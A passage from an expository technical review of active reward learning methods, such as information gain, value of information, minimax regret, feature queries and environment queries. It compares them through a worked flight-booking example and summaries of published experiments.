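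The volume removal formula gives a high score to a question that splits the hypotheses evenly, but also to one whose answer is a coin toss. The 6-or-8 question scores 0.489, while a choice between two copies of the 8-dollar flight scores 0.5, the maximum for two options. Either answer to the second question halves the weight of every hypothesis, so the total shrinks but the belief is unchanged after rescaling. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question whose options are all identical is always a global optimum for volume removal. Information gain avoids this problem because it gives such a question the lowest possible score.

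One explanation for why volume removal works in practice is that the optimisation is hard and tends to stop at a local optimum before it reaches the useless global one. The method's theoretical guarantee doesn't help much. Greedy selection provably removes nearly as much volume as possible, but *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* points out that this is the volume of the unscaled belief, which is a poor measure of learning.

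Even when the options differ, they may be too close for a person to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second considered equally likely. To split that range in half, the robot would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The second term of information gain lowers the score of such questions, because people answer almost at random when the options are nearly equal to them.

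They tested both criteria with simulated users and with people. In four simulated settings, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning of the reward weights. Then 15 participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. For the car and the tossing robot, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

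The participants compared trajectories, but the formula is the same when the options are reward functions judged by their behaviour, so I expect the advantage to carry over. As Bıyık and colleagues note, though, the method is only as good as its model of the person. In that model, a question is hard only when the options have similar true reward. Choosing between two very different routes would count as easy if their total rewards were far apart, even if the person found their merits hard to weigh against each other.

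### Scoring a question by the decisions it could change

Information gain treats a bit about one weight as worth the same as a bit about any other. An alternative is to ask how much better the machine would act after hearing the answer. In decision theory this is the expected value of information, which *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) writes as

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(Q) = \sum_{w \in Q} P(w \mid Q)\; EU^*(b_w) - EU^*(b).$$

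Here $b$ is the current belief, $b_w$ is the belief after answer $w$, and $EU^*$ is the expected reward of the best available action under a belief.

The new list from earlier has an 8-dollar overnight flight and a 10-dollar daytime flight, both nonstop. At even odds, the machine buys the overnight flight, for an expected reward of −9.5. If the designer answers the 6-or-8 question with the 8-dollar flight, the machine switches to the daytime ticket, and the expected reward is −10 instead of the −10.6 it would be with the overnight ticket. If she picks the 6-dollar flight, the machine keeps the overnight ticket, and the expected reward is −8.7. The weighted average is about −9.25, so the question is worth 25 cents. The 7-or-8 question is worth 2 cents, and knowing her penalty for certain would be worth 50 cents.

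On the training list, the 7-dollar flight is the best purchase whether or not the designer minds flying overnight. No answer about the overnight penalty can change what the machine buys, so the same calculation gives every question about it a value of zero. A machine that chose questions only to improve its training decisions would therefore have no reason to ask about the penalty the designer forgot.

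Value of information has better theory behind it, but calculating it usually takes too much computation. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, avoid this problem for questions that ask a user to pick her favourite product from a set. Under very general assumptions, the best set to ask about is also the best set to recommend, meaning the one from which her choice would have the highest expected utility. Both need a good product for each taste she might plausibly have. Finding the best recommendation set is a submodular problem, which justifies building the set greedily. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses this result to build sets that are guaranteed at least 63% of the optimal value under some models of how users respond. Viappiani and Boutilier also provide worst-case guarantees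 for users who make errors.

The result depends on the machine asking about the same products it will later recommend. In active inverse reward design, the options come from the training environment, but the decisions that matter come later. On the training list, a perfectly reliable designer would get an average reward of −8.5 from any pair that includes the 7-dollar flight, and −12 from the 6-or-8 pair. The best recommendation set would therefore always include the 7-dollar flight, the option that makes questions uninformative, so the greedy guarantee applies to a criterion that leads to the wrong question.

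#### Minimax regret

Some methods avoid probabilities altogether. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) assume only that the true reward $r$ lies in a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible rewards, for example because the user has given an upper and a lower bound for each one. Their machine chooses the policy $\pi$, a rule for acting in each situation, that solves

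$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \max_{\pi'} \; \big[ V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi) \big],$$

where $V_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that $\pi$ earns under $r$. In words, it minimises the largest regret that any possible reward could cause. This is less cautious than the worst-case planning used in Lavaland. On the new flight list, where a worst-case planner buys the daytime ticket, the largest possible regret is 2 for that ticket and 1 for the overnight one, so a machine that minimises regret and must choose one of them buys the overnight ticket.

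Regan and Boutilier ask whether the reward for a particular action in a particular situation is at least some number. They choose each question by a rule of thumb, without computing how much it would reduce the minimax regret. They ask about a reward that is still very uncertain and that either the current solution or the policy an adversary would use against it collects often. They compared this rule with always halving the widest remaining interval, which is closer to reducing uncertainty for its own sake.

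On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, their rule brought the minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point the uncertainty intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Halving the widest interval cut the total length to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a second task, allocating computing resources among servers, their rule brought regret almost to zero while asking about only 12% of the 900 situation-action pairs. Although the answers came from a simulated user who never made mistakes, these results are strong evidence that a machine can find an optimal policy for a given environment while most of the reward is still uncertain.

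#### Information about which policy is best

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) combines the two ideas by measuring how much an answer would reveal about which decision is best. In its example, a robot can collect food for only four time steps, and two routes might be optimal. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods.

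Their method first samples several rewards from the belief and finds a good policy for each. Among these candidates, it picks the two policies whose difference in total reward $G$ is most uncertain:

$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi, \pi'} H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi')\big).$$

The machine then asks the question with the highest information gain about the difference $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$. Once no question can provide more information about such differences, the machine can identify the best candidate, even if it still can't determine how much reward any of them earns.

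With simulated feedback, the method of Lindner and colleagues often did much better than simpler ones. In one task, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the method had a regret of 2.4, compared with 13.3 for plain information gain and 11.8 for random questions. With a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 17.2 and 15. Both simpler methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, including parts that were irrelevant to improving the policy. The new method's first questions were about movements near the robot's starting position, and later ones covered other parts of the corridor as the policy improved.

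Results on other tasks were less one-sided. In a driving simulator, the advantage over plain information gain was small. On standard robot locomotion tasks, the method learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few cases. Its corridor runs also took about 40 hours with frequent policy updates, compared with 2 or 3 for the simpler methods. Lindner and colleagues warn that a method designed to find a good policy in one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises to others.

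#### Learning only the differences that matter

A more general approach lets the engineer define what counts as a difference between two rewards. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, introduce a function $f(r, r')$ that is high when two rewards agree in the relevant respect, such as ranking a given set of trajectories in the same way. The machine chooses the question that maximises

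$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{r, r' \sim b_w}\big[f(r, r')\big]\Big].$$

To score a question, the machine simulates an answer, draws two rewards from the updated belief and uses a function $f$ to measure how well they agree, then averages over many draws and all answers. Once every reward that is still possible agrees by this measure, further questions are pointless, even if the weights remain uncertain. Ellis and colleagues show that a suitable choice of $f$ reduces the formula to ordinary information gain. They also rewrite the formula so that the machine can sample from its current belief once and reuse the sample for every question, without computing an optimal policy for each reward.

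They tested transfer, where the machine asks questions in one setting and uses the learned reward in another. In the first test, 10 of the 15 trajectory features followed a different distribution in the target setting. In the second, the machine had to learn where a robot should hold a spoon to feed a patient. It asked about movements of one type of robot arm and then applied the reward to another type. In the third, it learned a measure of writing quality from posts on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. Versions of the new criterion beat information gain in all three tests. Simulated users answered the questions, and about 95% of their answers agreed with their true rewards.

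The machine needed some information about the target setting to get this advantage. Ellis and colleagues say the trajectories used to compare rewards should represent the environment where the machine will be used. If the trajectories came from the flight designer's training list instead, and rewards counted as agreeing when they led to the same choice of flight, rewards with and without an overnight penalty would agree perfectly.

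### Bits or decisions

The main criticism of information gain is that information about the weights may never change what the machine does, which would waste some of the limited number of questions people will answer. Regan and Boutilier's results and the corridor experiments support this criticism. Wilde and colleagues raised the same objection and built their method to compare two plausible sets of weights whose best paths would each perform poorly if the other set were true.

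One argument for using information gain is that nobody knows in advance which information about the reward will turn out to be useless. When the machine asks its questions, it may not know what environments it will face, and the training environment can be a poor guide to them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), which uses information gain to choose environments, points out that a machine that has identified the true reward weights exactly will have no regret in deployment. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses information gain to select environments and describes it as the most common criterion in Bayesian experimental design.

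This reply is convincing if the machine can ask enough questions to learn nearly everything, as it could in Mindermann and colleagues' simulations. Identifying one of a million equally likely rewards takes 19.9 bits, and 20 questions with five options each could provide up to 46. Their method often recovered the true reward completely, and the order in which it had learned the weights then no longer mattered. With only three such questions, the machine could get at most 7 bits, so it would matter a great deal which bits it got.

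Mindermann and colleagues' environments also suited information gain because the features had the same distribution in training and in the new environments, so no weight became much more or less important after training. Ellis and colleagues deliberately made the distributions differ, and information gain fell behind. Mindermann and colleagues compared information gain only with random questions and full inverse reward design, so their results don't show how a decision-focused criterion would have done in the same environments.

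A compromise is to score questions by how much they affect decisions across a sample of environments the machine might face. Lindner and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, and Ellis and colleagues' method already uses its set of trajectories this way. The sample doesn't have to depend on the designer's foresight. If she wrote the flight lists herself, she might forget overnight flights again, but a few hundred real lists would include them. If no such sample is available, information gain seems the safer choice, since it would still lead the machine to ask about the overnight penalty even when the answer wouldn't affect decisions on the training list.

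## Asking the designer to set the weights of a few features

A question can have a high information gain and still be hard to answer. When two reward functions differ on many weights, some differences favour one and some the other, and the designer has to work out which is better overall. Mindermann and colleagues therefore propose another type of question, the feature query, in which the machine fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest.

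To build a feature query with $K$ free weights, the machine picks $K$ features and gives every other weight a value. If $S$ is the set of free features and $v(i)$ is the value the machine gives to weight $i$, the designer is choosing from the set

$$Q = \{\, w : w_i = v(i) \text{ for every } i \notin S \,\}.$$

Once the designer sets the free weights, she has chosen a complete reward function. The machine interprets this choice the same way it would in a discrete query, by comparing the behaviour that reward function produces with the behaviour the other settings would have produced. Mindermann and colleagues imagine an interface with a slider for each free weight, so that she can see how the machine's behaviour changes as she adjusts it.

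### What the fixed weights do

The machine could ask the designer how many dollars she would pay to avoid an overnight flight. Mindermann and colleagues do not ask this because people find it hard to state their true weights. With the other weights fixed, each slider position produces particular behaviour in the training environment, so she can judge that behaviour without worrying about what the same number would do in an unusual case.

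The fixed weights also determine which behaviours she is comparing. Take the three training flights again, and let the overnight weight be free. Assume that it can take nine evenly spaced values from −9 to 9, that the machine breaks ties at random, and that, as before, $\beta$ is 1 and an overnight penalty of 3 or 0 is equally likely. The value of the question then depends heavily on the two fixed weights:

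| Price weight | Stop weight | What the overnight weight changes | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | The 7-dollar flight wins unless the penalty exceeds 6, then the 8-dollar flight | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0 | Any penalty selects the 8-dollar flight, any bonus one of the overnight flights | 0.11 |
| −1 | 0 | The 6-dollar flight wins unless the penalty exceeds 2, then the 8-dollar flight | 0.29 |

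The top row uses the designer's correct weights for price and stops, but the question gives almost no information because the nonstop flight comes out best at nearly every setting she would consider. Ignoring stops gives a reward function she would never want to use, but it removes the 7-dollar flight from the choice and brings the question close to the 0.30 bits that the 6-or-8 question gives.

Because the machine looks only at behaviour, it also discards some of what she tells it. Suppose she correctly sets the overnight weight to exactly −3. In the bottom row, the machine learns only that she prefers the 8-dollar flight to the 6-dollar one, as it would from any setting below −2. In the top row, it would learn almost nothing from the same number. Mindermann and colleagues count it as an advantage that a designer can set weights directly without looking at trajectories, but their formula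 doesn't take into account whether the number itself is right. A wrong number does no harm, though, as long as it produces the behaviour she wants.

### Searching for a good feature query

A continuous slider allows infinitely many reward functions, but the machine can compute information gain exactly only for a finite set. Mindermann and colleagues therefore limited the values each weight could take during the search to nine for one free weight, five each for two, and three each for three. This gives 9, 25 or 27 possible answers, so an answer can provide at most 3.2, 4.6 or 4.8 bits, compared with 2.3 for a discrete query with five options. More values helped the search little, and the designer's own sliders can be as fine as she likes.

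The machine chooses the free features greedily. It tries each feature in turn as the only free one, looks for good fixed weights for the others, and keeps the feature with the highest information gain. It adds more features in the same way until it has $K$, then tunes the fixed weights one last time.

Tuning the fixed weights is harder because there are 19 of them when only one of the 20 weights is free. Mindermann and colleagues use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction improves the score. This fails with an ordinary planner because small changes in the weights usually leave the best behaviour unchanged. In the top row of the table, for example, weakening the stop penalty doesn't change which flight wins at low overnight penalties until the stop penalty falls below 1 dollar. The researchers instead use soft value iteration, a planning method that makes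 better actions more likely without always choosing the best one. Its behaviour changes smoothly with the weights, so the machine can calculate which way to move them.

Gradient descent can still get stuck at a setting that is only locally best. The machine therefore tries 20 random settings first, then takes 20 gradient steps from the best of them. Starting this way improved results considerably. Random search alone works reasonably well, so the method doesn't strictly need a planner of this kind.

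Selecting a feature query takes more computation than selecting a discrete one. A feature query can use any weights, including ones outside the proxy pool, so the machine has to plan during the search rather than rely on trajectories it computed in advance. Even with the most computationally demanding settings, Mindermann and colleagues report only a few seconds per question on one GPU. But their environments were small, and the time would increase with the difficulty of planning.

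### Results with simulated designers

To find out which parts of the search matter, Mindermann and colleagues compared three ways of building questions with one free weight. They picked the free feature at random, picked it for its information gain, or optimised both the free feature and the fixed weights. In the two simpler versions, they set all the fixed weights to zero. As in their other experiments, they had a program answer the questions and gave the machine that program's $\beta$.

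Optimising both the free feature and the fixed weights worked best, but choosing only the free feature also gave good results and saved computation. This is a little surprising because, when all other weights are zero, only the sign of the free weight affects which behaviour is best. Its size affects only how consistently the soft planner pursues that behaviour. With 20 features, the machine can ask only 20 such questions. In Chilly World, each question is whether to approach an object or stay away from it. Nonzero fixed weights let the machine ask about trade-offs, such as how close to a cold object it should pass on the way to a hot one.

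Mindermann and colleagues also compared feature queries with discrete queries by adding up the regret after every question, which favors methods that learn early. Feature queries were effective even with one free weight, though the researchers don't say which type is better overall. The comparison counts the questions but doesn't measure the effort of answering them, and a person might need a while to adjust three sliders.

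### Linear questions about a nonlinear reward

The designer's true reward may not be a weighted sum of the features she understands. For example, she might tolerate a stop or an overnight flight, but hate changing planes at three in the morning. A reward function that is linear in those two features can't express this, because it has no term for their combination.

The machine can learn about a nonlinear true reward even when its questions offer only linear rewards, because any candidate true reward can score the behaviour that a linear proxy leads to. Mindermann and colleagues tested this with quadratic true rewards, which, for 20 features, add 190 products of two different features and 20 squares. Actively chosen feature queries still worked well, and they beat both randomly chosen feature queries and full inverse reward design.

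For comparison, the researchers ran a version that wrongly assumed the true reward was linear. The machine became confident in a wrong answer, ending with a low-entropy belief but high regret in the test environments.

In the flight example, suppose the designer doesn't mind flying overnight in general, but a stop on an overnight flight lowers her reward by an extra 3 dollars. Her true rewards for the 6-dollar and 8-dollar flights are then −14 and −13, the same as if she had an overnight penalty of 3. A machine that considers only linear rewards will attribute her choice of the 8-dollar flight to an overnight penalty. If she makes that choice three times, the probability it assigns to the penalty rises above 0.99 and the entropy falls to 0.04 bits. On a new list with a nonstop overnight flight for 8 dollars and a nonstop daytime flight for 10, it buys the daytime ticket and wastes 2 dollars.

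This failure matters because the machine can't detect it from its own calculations. Bayes' rule divides probability among the candidates on the list, so one can receive nearly all of it just by being less wrong than the others. Expected information gain then falls towards zero, and a machine that uses this as its signal to stop asking would stop here. If the list had included the penalty for overnight stops, the probability would have remained split between the competing explanations. In the successful test, the machine was given the information that the true reward was quadratic, and its list included that reward. The result shows that linear questions can be informative about nonlinear rewards, but an engineer still has to supply a broad enough set of candidates.

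### Asking whether a feature matters

Mindermann and colleagues ask the designer for numerical weights. People may find it more natural to say which features matter, and several groups have studied that with human participants.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, first studied the questions people ask when learning a task. Twelve participants watched two videos of each of four tasks, such as building a "sandwich" from coloured circles, and could ask the experimenter questions before and while trying each task themselves. They asked an average of about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were about a feature of the task, such as whether the top layer had to be green, 14% were about whether an action was correct, and 4% were requests for another demonstration. Most questions could be answered with yes or no.

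In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. The robot asked scripted questions of each kind. Thirteen participants ranked the feature questions as the smartest. Ten found it easiest to say whether a movement was correct and five found the feature questions easiest, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant. Feature questions took 7.2 seconds to answer on average, compared with 3.3 for judging a movement and 24 for giving a demonstration. Excluding participants who needed the question repeated, the average for feature questions was 4.1 seconds.

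Each type of question always went with the same skill, so the rankings could partly reflect the skills. Cakmak and Thomaz also didn't run a learning algorithm, so "smartest" is an opinion about the questions, not a measure of what the robot learned from them. One participant's complaint is still relevant to reward design. This person couldn't answer yes or no when asked whether the robot could pour at different heights, because "it depended". Fixing the weights and specifying the environment is one way to settle what the answer depends on. People seem to do something similar without prompting, since 59% of the feature questions in the first experiment came with a gesture or an example using the objects on the table. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features (2025)* handles the same difficulty by showing a person two situations and asking in which one the robot better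 respects a named feature.

### Asking which feature explains a preference

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a feature question to an ordinary comparison. After choosing between two trajectories, the user names the feature most responsible for the difference. The model of the user gives a feature a higher probability of being named if it has a large weight and differs a lot between the two trajectories:

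$$P(f \mid w^*, Q) \propto \exp\big(\beta_f \, w^*_f \, |\phi_f(\xi_A) - \phi_f(\xi_B)|\big).$$

Here $\beta_f$ is a separate rationality parameter for feature answers. The formula suits features that the user wants more of, but it makes a strongly disliked feature less likely to be named than an irrelevant one, so for the flights we have to use the absolute value of each weight.

Suppose the designer picks the 8-dollar flight over the 6-dollar one and gives overnight travel as the reason. With both rationality parameters at 1, she would give that reason with probability 0.71 if her penalty is 3 and 0.11 if it is 0. Her choice of flight raises the machine's probability that the penalty is 3 to 0.86, and her reason raises it to 0.98. The reason is about as informative as the choice, provided that the two answers are independent once her true reward is known, as Basu and colleagues assume.

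The experiments used driving preferences with seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. Each option was the best trajectory for some plausible reward function, so users were in effect comparing rewards. With simulated users and 20 different true rewards, adding the feature question improved the weight estimates and lowered regret over up to 40 questions. The advantage shrank as the simulated feature answers became less reliable, and disappeared when they were random.

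In a small pilot study with people, the estimated rationality parameter for comparisons was unexpectedly higher when users also answered feature questions (5.65) than when they answered comparisons alone (1.6). Basu and colleagues suggest that this is because the combined method selects trajectories that differ in only a few features. If so, the result supports the idea behind feature queries, that people judge more accurately when fewer things change at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) take another approach and tell people what to look at before they answer.

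In the main study, ten students answered 20 questions of each type and then compared the learned driving styles in ten new situations. They chose the style learned with feature questions 74% of the time. But each combined question asked for two answers, so that method could collect up to twice as many, although participants could skip when they were unsure. The study doesn't show which method would work better given the same amount of the user's time.

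Basu and colleagues also let simulated users skip a feature question when no feature stood out. For the one true reward they tested, skipping raised its final probability from 0.012 to 0.016. But the probability fell to 0.003 when they made the machine's user model more accurate by specifying in advance when users would skip. They suspect that this model interacted poorly with volume removal, the criterion they used to select questions.

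Mindermann and colleagues cite this work as evidence that asking about a few features can be efficient. The support is indirect because Basu and colleagues asked users to name a feature, not to set a weight.

### Learning from the features people leave out

When someone explains a choice by mentioning two features, a listener may conclude that the others don't matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) uses this inference to get more data from each answer. Users compare two examples, then compare them again feature by feature, and describe which features were important. The method then swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two examples and assumes that the preference stays the same.

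Swapping the values of features the designer didn't mention can produce false claims about her preferences. Suppose she prefers a 6-dollar daytime flight to an 8-dollar overnight one and mentions only that it flies during the day. Swapping the prices produces the claim that she would also prefer an 8-dollar daytime flight to a 6-dollar overnight one. That is true if her penalty for flying overnight is 3 dollars, but false if it is 1 dollar. She may care about price but have left it out because it favored the same flight as her main reason. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the comparison, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

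The first test of the method was choosing mushrooms with six features, with simulated users who answered perfectly. The method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than comparisons alone, especially when only one or three features affected the reward. It also did better on a flight-booking task with eight features and 20 reward functions, where people provided the descriptions and GPT-4 extracted the relevant features.

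Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each of three types of question, to answer 30 mushroom questions each. The results again favoured the full method. But the researchers gave the participants reward functions to use instead of their own tastes and taught them to calculate the scores. The study therefore shows that people can report weights they have just read, but not that they can work out which features drive their own preferences. That is the difficult part for a designer who has forgotten about overnight flights.

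The findings about effort are also hard to interpret. Compared with people who answered only plain comparisons, those who also compared individual features found the task harder and more frustrating, and took longer. People who did both and also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase on any of these measures. Peng and colleagues take this to mean that descriptions make the process more natural, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed an increase in effort.

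### Choosing the features before asking about them

All these methods need features that the designer can understand, and someone has to choose them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) includes that step. The designer lists her objectives and keeps asking why each one matters until she reaches the fundamental ones. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time. She then chooses a measurable quantity for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds.

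The list will probably contain redundant measurements. Shi and Knox represent the causal relationships between them as a graph, and count a measurement as covered if it is in the reward function or if all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm finds the minimum-cost set that covers everything the designer cares about. This assumes that somebody knows what causes what. Replacing a measurement with its causes can also be a problem because the next step uses a linear reward. If tiredness depends on the combination of a stop and an overnight flight, no weighted sum of those two causes can express the true reward.

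To find the weights, the method asks the designer to compare pairs of invented trajectories. Each answer rules out part of the remaining space of weights, and the machine chooses the next pair so that it cuts through the centre of what is left. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the logarithm of the precision required. The three-flight list could never place the overnight penalty more precisely than between 2 and 6. With invented flights, seven correct answers would narrow a penalty between 0 and 9 dollars to a range of 7 cents.

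Shi and Knox assume that every answer is correct. But as the range narrows, the options become nearly equal to the designer, and she is more likely to make mistakes. If her penalty is 3 dollars and $\beta$ is 1, she will answer wrongly about 48% of the time when the machine asks whether she would pay 3.10. A single mistake permanently rules out the true weights. Her answers can never contradict each other, but only because the method never asks a question that could expose an error. Shi and Knox present no experiments, so we don't know how well the method would work with people.

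Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, leave the choice of features to language models. One copy of Gemini 3 plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they turn a task description into a small set of measurable features with a plausible range for each. The researchers draw values from these ranges to create imagined trajectories, then ask which of two is better. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, which the researchers expect to make the choice easier, though they haven't tested this. Each comparison resembles a feature query with two free weights, because the features with equal values cancel out.

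If the designer answered every question personally, they would have to make 1,000 error-free comparisons or 2,000 noisy ones, far more than the 20 questions in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments. In one set of tests, the labels came from the true reward, and in another, Gemini 3 answered after reading a description of the objectives, so no person made any of the comparisons. With Gemini 3 answering, the designer would only have to write the description, including what to avoid and how to balance competing goals. In the tests, however, even the descriptions meant to be realistic came from a language model that had seen a summary of the true reward.

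Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each learned reward by how well its ranking of 500 trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. For one of the two true rewards in a simulated insulin task, their method scored 0.85 using a realistic description. A reward function that the language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. In a traffic task, however, direct prompting scored 0.27 and their method scored close to zero. The choice of features had a large effect in the insulin task, where features designed by the language models led to scores of 0.74 and 0.71 for the two true rewards, compared with 0.44 and 0.07 for the raw measurements.

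Imagined trajectories let the machine ask about any combination of features without planning, but some of these combinations may be physically impossible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say a study with domain experts is needed to find out whether people can judge them sensibly. Feature queries avoid this problem by using only behaviour that the machine can produce in the training environment. However, if the training list contains no overnight flights, the machine buys the same ticket whatever the overnight weight is, so it learns nothing from the designer's answer.

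## Showing the designer environments where the reward may fail

The machine can't learn anything about the overnight weight from a training list without overnight flights, and the training map in Lavaland has the same gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left lava out of that map, so the robot takes the same path whether its reward penalises lava or ignores it. The machine has to ask about a different environment, because even with longer lists of options or extra sliders, the designer would still only be comparing behaviours that never touch lava.

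### What one environment can't reveal

A training environment can leave weights undetermined even when every feature appears in it. On the three-flight list, the designer's weights of −1 on price, −5 on stops and −3 on overnight travel give scores of −14, −10 and −13. Weights of −0.5, −4.5 and −2 give −9.5, −5.5 and −8.5. Each score is 4.5 points higher, so the differences between flights are the same, and designers with either set of weights would answer any question about this list with the same probabilities. But the first designer would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 to avoid flying overnight, while the second would pay 9 and 4. If a new list offers a nonstop overnight flight for 8 dollars and a nonstop daytime flight for 11.50, the first designer wants the overnight flight and the second wants the daytime one.

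The earlier calculations escaped this problem by assuming that the machine already knew the price weight. Three flights allow only two independent comparisons, and there are three weights to learn. For any environment $M$, the comparisons it allows depend on the directions spanned by differences in features:

$$\mathcal{V}(M) = \mathrm{span}\{\phi(\xi) - \phi(\xi') : \xi, \xi' \text{ possible in } M\}.$$

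Changing the weights at right angles to all these directions does not affect any comparison in $M$. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that when a second environment adds a direction the first lacks, even unlimited, error-free feedback in the first leaves some wrong weights that feedback in the second would rule out. For the flights, the pair at 8 and 11.50 dollars supplies the missing direction.

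Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same amount to every state's reward, or doubling all the rewards, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. They separate this from ambiguity that a further experiment could remove. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent might also value another square, y, but in this maze it would behave the same way whether or not it did. Moving the walls shows that it does value y, and moving them again shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

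### Asking for a reward in a new environment

An environment query shows the designer a new environment and asks for a reward function that works there. Jerry He and Anca Dragan built a method around such queries in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. Engineers already write a reward for a few representative situations, then revise it each time they run into one where it produces bad behaviour, sometimes after the product is in use. The method tries to find those situations during development.

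Suppose the assistant shows the flight designer a list with two nonstop flights, an overnight one for 8 dollars and a daytime one for 10. Her reward, which covers only price and stops, selects the overnight flight. She sees the mistake and adds the overnight penalty she had forgotten. Like the earlier choice between the 6-dollar and 8-dollar flights, this list weighs 2 dollars against flying overnight, so with $\beta = 1$ her answer also raises the probability of a penalty of 3 from 0.50 to 0.86. But this time she doesn't have to compare two flights she would never buy.

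The model of the designer is the one from inverse reward design, extended to a set of environments $\mathcal{M} = \{M_1, \ldots, M_n\}$:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \mathcal{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde{w}, M_i})\Big).$$

Here $\xi_{\tilde{w}, M_i}$ is the best trajectory in environment $M_i$ according to the proxy $\tilde{w}$, and $R_{w^*}$ scores that trajectory with the true weights. The machine adds up these true rewards across environments, so a proxy that does badly in one environment can still be a likely choice if it does well enough in the others.

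He and Dragan allow two ways of answering. In joint design, the designer writes one reward that works in all the environments so far, and the machine multiplies its current belief by the likelihood above:

$$P_{i+1}(w) \propto P_i(w)\, P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w, \mathcal{M}_i).$$

In independent design, she writes a reward for the newest environment alone, and the machine replaces the set $\mathcal{M}_i$ with the single environment $M_i$.

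Joint and independent design give nearly the same result for the flights. Across both lists, linear rewards can produce only four combinations of purchases. With joint design, the designer has a 0.70 probability of picking a reward that results in buying the 7-dollar flight from the first list and the daytime flight from the second if her penalty is 3, and a 0.12 probability if it is 0. After she picks such a reward, the belief that her penalty is 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.86, as it does with independent design. The first list adds almost no information because the 7-dollar flight is best under either hypothesis.

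Joint design is more work for the designer, because she has to check each draft against every environment so far, and a change that fixes the behaviour in the tenth may spoil it in the third. In return, she ends up with one reward function that she has tested in every environment and could use directly. He and Dragan cite an earlier user study in which people found independent design less of a burden. However, the answers it produces may conflict. A reward that penalises only overnight travel works for the new list of flights but leads to the wrong choice from the old one, so the machine has to combine the answers in its belief about the reward and plan with that belief.

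The update in joint design also relies on the doubtful assumption that, given the true reward, each new reward the designer writes is independent of her earlier ones. If she edits her last draft, she carries its mistakes forward, and the update counts the same mistake as new evidence in every round. Independent design is less prone to this problem because each environment enters the calculation only once.

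### Choosing which environment to show

The machine should behave well after deployment, in environments it can't examine in advance, so He and Dragan choose which environments to show the designer by their expected information gain about the true reward, looking one question ahead.

Predicting which proxies the designer might write in each candidate environment takes the most computation in that calculation. He and Dragan skip it by assuming, for this step only, that the designer would write her true reward exactly. The machine draws a reward $w^*$ from its belief, sets $\tilde{w} = w^*$, updates a copy of the belief as if it had received that answer, and measures the remaining entropy. They report that this works well in practice.

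For the list with the 8-dollar and 10-dollar flights, the shortcut gives a gain of 0.32 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.30. For the original three-flight list, the shortcut gives less than 0.001 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.018. The machine can learn about the penalty from the original list only through the designer's mistakes, and the shortcut assumes that she makes none. Both calculations give a far larger gain for the new list, so the machine would choose it either way.

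The machine stores its belief as 500 particles, each one possible set of weights. After an answer, it scores each particle by how well the particle explains the designer's reward, then draws 500 particles from the current ones in proportion to these scores, so likely particles appear several times and unlikely ones drop out. The likelihood contains a sum over all the rewards the designer could have written, which He and Dragan approximate with a sample.

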